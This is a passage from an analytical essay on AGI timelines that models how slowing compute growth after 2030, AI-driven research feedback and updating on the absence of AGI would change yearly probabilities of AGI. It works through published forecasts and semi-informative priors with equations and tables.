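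If the finding is right, AI labour adds about as much effective compute each year as slower compute growth directly removes. Doubling twelvefold annual growth, measured in OOMs, gives 2.16 OOMs of effective compute a year, an increase of 1.08. If AI labour supplies just over half of that increase, it adds about 0.55 OOMs a year. Slowing compute growth from fourfold to 1.3-fold a year directly removes 0.49 OOMs a year, before any effect on algorithms. But this comparison assumes that capability gains translate evenly into effective compute and that AI labour would be as useful if compute were growing slowly.

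That second assumption is doubtful, because a one-time increase in research speed raises the rate of progress only temporarily. If AI tools double the speed of research and then stop improving, algorithms improve faster for a while, but the remaining ideas also become harder to find sooner. In the equation, with compute still growing fourfold a year, the doubling eventually puts algorithms six months ahead of their normal progress if λ = 1, or 20 months ahead if λ = 0.3.

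AI's contribution has to keep growing to offset a taper. If experiment compute grows only 1.3-fold a year, the research a company gets from its experiments must rise 3.1-fold a year at λ = 1, or 1.4-fold at λ = 0.3, to keep algorithms improving threefold a year. Over five years, these increases compound to about 280-fold at λ = 1 and about fivefold at λ = 0.3. This would only keep algorithmic progress steady. Algorithms would have to improve about ninefold a year to also make up for the slower growth of training compute.

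### When the feedback is strong enough

Better models can do more of the research that improves AI, so AI's contribution to progress could keep growing. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to represent this feedback loop. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the point of full coding automation, bending it downwards for slower growth in compute and labour and upwards for AI's help with research. The model also allows horizons to grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon.

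In the model, AI helps research in two ways. AI that writes code lets a company carry out its experiments faster, and AI with better *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing directions and learning from results, gets more out of each experiment. Further improvements in coding add less and less, because the company eventually has more code than compute to run it on. Compute limits the gains from research taste less, and the AI Futures Project expects research taste to drive most of any self-sustaining acceleration.

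Whether progress accelerates without more compute then depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The project's simulations range from an acceleration that reaches superintelligence within months of full research automation to one that stalls until developers get more compute.

A small addition to the earlier equation shows what this means for a taper. Suppose that research effort also rises with effective compute, raised to a power m. In the long run, algorithmic progress becomes:

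OOMs per year from algorithms = (λ + m) ÷ (β − m) × OOMs per year of compute

As long as m is smaller than β, algorithmic progress still ends up proportional to compute growth. AI labour raises the overall pace, and a taper eventually cuts that pace by the same percentage as it would without AI labour, but the cut takes longer. At λ = 1, with algorithms improving threefold a year when a hard stall begins, the pace halves after 0.7 years if AI does none of the research, 1.4 years if m is half of β, and about seven years if m is nine-tenths of β. A drop that slow matters much less in the 2030s than its final size suggests.

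If m equals β, algorithmic progress doesn't slow when compute stops growing, and if m is larger than β, it accelerates. In both cases, the predicted drop disappears for as long as the feedback holds. Continued compute growth is not the reason, because progress is rapid under both the hard stall and the taper.

No one has measured m well, and the forecasts are sensitive to it. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, the expected date for full coding automation moved back three to five years. This was mainly because the project changed how the model treats AI's help with research, and less because of new evidence about AI since its previous forecast.

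The main argument against strong feedback is that experiments need compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress on fixed hardware. Beyond some point, extra researchers, human or AI, may have nothing useful to do until more chips arrive. In the equation, m would then shrink towards zero as research became more automated, and algorithmic progress would again slow along with compute growth.

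After METR's assessment, Tom Davidson, who wrote that note, revisited the question in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He reasons that research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a compute bottleneck, which rules out bottlenecks that are severe from the start. He thinks they could still appear later, which he always considered more plausible. He also separates AI's contribution from that of reinforcement learning, which allowed the same amount of research to produce more progress.

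Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will then accelerate without more compute. One reason he still has doubts is that many algorithmic advances may emerge only at new scales of training. If so, progress could be much slower when companies can't scale up their training runs, even if AI systems do all the research.

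## The annual probability if 2030 passes without AGI

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, several more years of fast compute growth will have failed to produce it. A forecaster's expectations from then on should depend on how much probability she had left for later years and why she thinks AGI hasn't arrived.

### What published forecasts leave for later

In March 2025, Todd gave roughly even odds to transformative AI by around 2030 and to a slowdown. He mentioned that scaling might slow gradually and push AGI into the early 2030s, but did not give this a separate probability. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours put 40% on a fast scenario, 30% on a medium one (before 2036) and 30% on everything else. The gradual slowdown is the medium scenario. Developers who are already close by 2029 would probably still build an automated coder in the early 2030s. AGI might then follow a year later, or take another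 three to ten years.

These odds leave a lot of probability for the early 2030s. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, half of the remaining 60 percentage points fall in the next six years. Someone who reached 2030 without transformative AI and still trusted these odds would therefore give it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. In March 2025, Todd gave the same 50% chance to its arrival by around 2030, which was then about as far away.

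A larger drop comes after 2035. If the last 30 percentage points were spread evenly over 2036 to 2065, the annual probability would be one point, down from five in the years before. Some of those 30 points may represent the chance that AGI never arrives, since Todd's long scenario has no end date.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave much less probability for the 2030s, and they have changed quickly. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later, they moved a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to 2027, mainly because they inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version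 of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI surpassing top human experts before 2028 at 50%, the middle of the 35–65% range. She also gives 50% to 2028 and to 2029, each time assuming it hasn't happened yet. That leaves 12.5 percentage points for 2030 and later. Using 35% each time would leave 27 points, and using 65% would leave 4. The probability she assigns to each year in the 2030s therefore has to be much lower than the probability she assigns to 2027, even if compute keeps growing fourfold.

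Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is a little more cautious. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has long been a well-known forecaster with long timelines. In April 2025, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected the full automation of remote work to take about 30 years. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, about 15 years earlier than his old forecast implied. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo, his opponent in the discussion, gives it more than 50%.

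The next table converts Todd's and Erdil's forecasts into annual figures, starting from the beginning of 2027. Within each period, the percentage points are spread evenly across the years, and the conditional annual probability is held constant. For Erdil, the table treats the intelligence explosion and full automation as the same event, with a 50% chance of happening by the start of 2040.

| Forecast | Periods compared | Annual probability | Conditional annual probability |
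|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, if "fast" ends with 2029 | 2027–2029, then 2030–2035 | 13 points, then 5 | 16%, then 11% |
| Todd, if "fast" ends with 2028 | 2027–2028, then 2029–2035 | 20 points, then 4 | 23%, then 9% |
| Erdil | 2027–2028, then 2029–2039 | 10 points, then 3 | 11%, then 4% |

If Todd's fast scenario ends a year earlier, the conditional probability falls by 58% instead of 30%, so his odds are too rough to settle how big the drop is. The drop in Erdil's row is probably too large, because full automation could come years after an intelligence explosion, in which case less of the probability of full automation lies before 2029. The probability he gives to the early years also has little to do with compute growth, since it comes from the possibility that AI keeps improving itself on a fixed pool of chips.

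A forecaster can also expect compute growth to slow and still expect most of the change to come in the 2030s. Sevilla and Edelman expected such a slowdown on Epoch AI's 2025 podcast, but they discussed economic growth reaching 10% a year by 2035, about five times the rate typical of rich countries. They also said that their method of extending trend lines broke down by 2040. They gave no annual probabilities, so their view can't go in the table.

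### What three more years without AGI would teach

A coherent forecaster's conditional annual probability already accounts for AGI not having arrived, because it is the probability she expects to give in that case. In a made-up example, a forecaster at the start of 2027 gives 60% to the view that enough compute will produce AGI with roughly today's methods. She gives the other 40% to the view that AGI needs a missing idea, which has a 2% chance of being found each year regardless of compute. Algorithms otherwise stay fixed.

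Compute then grows fourfold a year for three years, which adds 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and AGI doesn't arrive. How much less confident she should be that more compute will lead to AGI depends on how widely she had spread her probability over the amount of compute AGI might require.

Suppose she spread her 60 points on compute evenly over ten OOMs. Developers have crossed 18% of that range, so 49.2 of those points remain. The missing idea had a 94% chance of not being found in three years, so 37.6 of the other 40 points remain. Compute now has 49.2 of the 86.8 remaining points, or 57%, only slightly below the original 60%.

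If she had spread the requirement over only two orders of magnitude, developers would have crossed 90% of the range. Only 5.8 of the 60 points would remain, and her confidence in compute would fall to 13%.

The table adds a forecaster in between and assumes that compute grows 1.5-fold a year from 2030.

| Spread of the requirement | Confidence in compute in 2030 | Conditional annual probability in 2029 | In 2030 | In 2032 | Total for the 2030s, given no AGI by 2030 |
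|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 OOMs | 57% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 20% |
| 4 OOMs | 47% | 12% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 2 OOMs | 13% | 30% | 14% | 2.0% | 29% |

The conditional annual probability falls by about 60% for the forecasters with wider spreads, then stays roughly level. Slower growth causes nearly all of that fall. For the forecaster who was confident of a near threshold, the probability falls by 93% within three years. In 2030 she still thinks AGI might be very close, but compute soon passes the highest requirement she thought plausible, and after that AGI depends only on someone finding the missing idea.

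Updating on the absence of AGI by 2030 makes the predicted drop much larger for people who expected AGI within a narrow range of compute, but barely changes it for people who had little idea where the threshold was. The middle forecaster assigns the highest probability to AGI in the 2030s. Her range is wide enough that failure by 2030 doesn't rule it out, and narrow enough that 1.5-fold growth covers most of what is left in a decade.

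If compute stopped growing in 2030, AGI could come only from the missing idea. The forecaster with the ten-OOM spread would then have a conditional annual probability of 0.9%, because she would still think AGI most likely needs more compute than will ever be available. The forecaster with the two-OOM spread would have 1.7%, because she would have mostly concluded that compute wasn't the obstacle.

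The AI Futures Project's November forecast is closest to the narrow case, though it considers the speed of AI research as well as compute. Its methods give central dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. If 2030 arrives without one, even the latest of those dates will have been too early by at least a year and a half. The forecasters would then have to decide whether AI speeds up research less than they thought or whether something is missing altogether, and the two answers lead to very different forecasts for the 2030s.

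### The reason for the delay matters more than the date

The example assumed that developers would increase compute 64-fold in three years, but they might not. 80,000 Hours cites a February 2025 forecast that gave a 25% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips for a couple of years. Todd and the AI Futures Project also give odds that assume no deliberate pause.

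Suppose that compute grows fourfold in 2027 and then stops growing until 2030. Although just as much time has passed without AGI, the forecaster with the two-OOM spread has seen developers test only 0.6 OOMs of it, so her confidence in compute falls to 53% instead of 13%. If growth resumes at 1.5-fold a year, her conditional annual probability is 7.6% in 2030 and doesn't fall for more than seven years.

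If compute does grow as expected, a forecaster in 2030 can look at what models can do with the extra compute. 80,000 Hours extrapolates from current trends that by 2028 models would complete software tasks that take humans a month, and a year or two later, tasks that take humans several years. If models reach those milestones but most office jobs still need people, that would support what Todd considers the strongest case against AGI by 2030, which is that AI becomes superhuman at well-defined tasks but stays poor at vague, long projects that depend on a lot of context. Reinforcement learning needs answers that someone can check, and such projects rarely have them. Todd gives the example of software engineers who become ten times as productive at coding but only about twice as productive overall, if coding is half their work.

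If models had instead stopped improving while compute kept growing, that would be stronger evidence that AGI requires a missing idea. If they were still improving in all areas but had not reached AGI, the simplest conclusion would be that AGI needs further scaling of current methods.

This is why the 11% a year in Todd's odds for the early 2030s is an average that may match nobody's estimate when the time comes. Suppose that in half of the futures without transformative AI by 2030, developers are visibly close and the chance of it arriving before 2036 is 80%, while in the other half the chance is 20%. The average is still 50%, but people in the first half would expect a 24% chance each year, which is higher than the 16% before the slowdown, and people in the second would expect less than 4%.

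The absence of AGI by 2030 would also be some evidence that compute growth will slow. Leading AI companies' revenue has more than tripled annually, and four more years of that growth would take it to roughly $10 trillion. Todd thinks systems that earned that much would be close to AGI. If AGI is still far off in 2030, revenue has therefore probably grown more slowly. In his sceptical scenario, AI companies run out of well-defined work to automate, open-source models catch up, profit margins shrink and investment becomes harder to increase.

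A forecaster who averages over possible growth rates should therefore give slower rates more weight in the futures where AGI hasn't arrived. For example, she might now think twofold and 1.3-fold annual growth are equally likely after 2030. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving before then in the futures that lead to twofold growth and a 20% chance in the others, then 1.3-fold growth is twice as likely as twofold growth given that AGI hasn't arrived. This lowers the expected number of OOMs added per year by about 15%, which adds to the much larger reduction from the end of fourfold growth.

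### Counting years or researchers instead of compute

All of this assumes that the chances for AGI to arrive come from increases in compute. Davidson (2021) left that open in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, and asked what someone should expect if they knew only that people had been trying to build AGI for some time without success.

His framework treats the effort as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. In the basic version, as Epoch AI explains, every calendar year is a trial. The forecaster picks a first-trial probability, p, which is the chance she would have given to success in the first year of AI research. She also picks a number of *virtual successes*, v, which sets how quickly failure should discourage her. With fewer virtual successes, each failure lowers her estimate more. After n failed trials:

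Chance of success in the next trial = v ÷ (v ÷ p + n)

With v = 1 and p = 1/2, this becomes Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2030, 74 years will have passed without it since the field began in 1956, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 76, or 1.3%, for 2030. But p = 1/2 means that AGI had an even chance of arriving in 1956. With p = 1/300, the chance for 2030 is 0.27%. Three more years without AGI would lower this estimate by less than 1% of its value.

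Davidson (2021), in *Report on semi-informative priors*, estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 across his preferred assumptions, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. He put the chance by 2100 at about 20%. These estimates are far below current forecasts because the method deliberately ignores how capable AI has become, so they are of little use for estimating the probability today. The framework is more useful for studying how a slowdown changes that probability, because Davidson also considered trials measured in researcher-years and in the compute used to develop AI.

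To compare these choices, suppose each uses one virtual success and gives a 1% conditional chance of AGI in 2029. For researchers, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years so far, and for compute, it is a fixed percentage increase in training compute. The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, so in this example the research workforce grows at that rate, about 41% a year, until 2030.

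| What counts as a trial | What happens from 2030 | Conditional chance in 2030 | In 2039 | Total for the 2030s, given no AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Anything | 0.99% | 0.91% | 9.1% |
| Researcher-years | Workforce keeps growing | 0.99% | 0.91% | 9.1% |
| Researcher-years | Workforce stops growing | 0.85% | 0.22% | 4.1% |
| Training compute | 2-fold growth | 0.50% | 0.48% | 4.8% |
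| Training compute | 1.5-fold growth | 0.29% | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| Training compute | 1.3-fold growth | 0.19% | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| Training compute | Hard stall | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If AGI depends on years elapsed, the annual probability doesn't drop, whether compute growth tapers or stops. If AGI depends on compute, the drop is almost the same as for an even spread over OOMs, because each OOM has nearly the same chance of being enough. If it depends on researcher-years, the drop is in between. Existing researchers keep working after hiring stops, so the total keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. In this case, a stall in compute growth would matter only through its effect on hiring.

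A forecaster who can't decide between the three definitions might give each a third of the weight. If compute then grows 1.5-fold and the research workforce stops growing, her annual probability of AGI falls by 29% in 2030 and by 53% by 2039. If she put all the weight on compute, it would fall by 71% at once. Uncertainty about what drives progress therefore makes the drop smaller and more gradual, but she would have to put nearly all the weight on calendar years to avoid it.

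There are good reasons not to treat each calendar year as an equal trial. Doing so would mean that a year of work in 1960, by a few researchers on machines far weaker than a phone, had the same chance of producing AGI as a year of work today. Davidson found that faster growth in researchers and compute made earlier AGI more likely. The choice of a first trial is also rather arbitrary, since nobody can say when people could first have built AGI.

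### New ideas from compute that has stopped growing

Even if the annual probability of AGI depends on compute, it may depend on how much is available rather than how fast it grows. A researcher with a million chips can test as many ideas next year as this year without adding more. If AGI requires a new paradigm, the large stock of chips installed by 2030 might make discovering that paradigm likely even if the stock stops growing.

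After years of fourfold growth, each year of a hard stall would use about 1.4 times as much compute as all the years before the stall combined. 80,000 Hours notes that with enough compute, researchers can search for better algorithms by brute force. Todd uses this to argue that slower compute growth will slow algorithmic progress too, but it also means that a large enough stock of chips could keep such searches going for as long as the chips last.

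Companies might also use a fixed stock of compute to train better models. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, developers let a model think for a long time about each question, train a new model to give the same answers immediately, and then repeat the process with the new model. Todd says DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go within a couple of days by essentially this process, without learning from any human games. But Go has clear rules for who wins, and the method would be much harder to use on problems where nobody can tell whether longer thinking has led to a better answer.

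The history of deep learning supports both sides. According to 80,000 Hours, its main ideas date from the 1970s and 1980s, but they succeeded only when researchers could combine them with enough data and computing power. Some of today's ideas may likewise be untried at the scale of 2030, and researchers could spend years testing them without any new chips. But they would eventually run out of such ideas, and in a hard stall they would lack the compute to make an idea work if it needed ten times what was available in 2030.

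The record also rules out the strongest version of the view, in which the chance of a new paradigm is proportional to the compute that researchers use each year. If that were true, a decade of compute growing fourfold a year would have made new paradigms about a million times as frequent. Todd counts only about one fundamental advance every ten years, such as deep learning or the transformer, the design behind current language models. Smaller advances, like reasoning models, have come every one or two years. Either compute has little to do with the timing of fundamental advances, or each one takes many times more experiments than the one before.

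Those explanations imply the same past rate of fundamental advances but different rates in the 2030s. Advances could depend on time alone, on the factor by which researchers increase the total compute they have ever used, or on the factor by which they increase the compute they use each year. The table gives the chance of at least one advance in the 2030s under each explanation, assuming that advances average one per decade when compute grows fourfold a year.

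| Growth in compute from 2030 | If time alone matters | If total compute so far matters | If yearly compute matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2-fold | 63% | 42% | 39% |
| 1.5-fold | 63% | 32% | 25% |
| 1.3-fold | 63% | 26% | 17% |
| None (hard stall) | 63% | 18% | 0% |

The middle column fits the argument from a large stock best, because experiments on existing chips keep adding to the total. It gives an 18% chance of a fundamental advance in a decade with no new compute, compared with 63% if growth continues. A taper to 1.5-fold growth would cut the 63% chance by half.

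A new paradigm might not be the one AGI needs, so these are not probabilities of AGI. They are still relevant to the earlier example, where the missing idea had a 2% chance of arriving each year regardless of compute. That adds up to 18% over the 2030s, a minimum that slower compute growth cannot reduce. If the idea's arrival instead depends on total compute so far, 1.5-fold growth lowers the 18% to about 7%.
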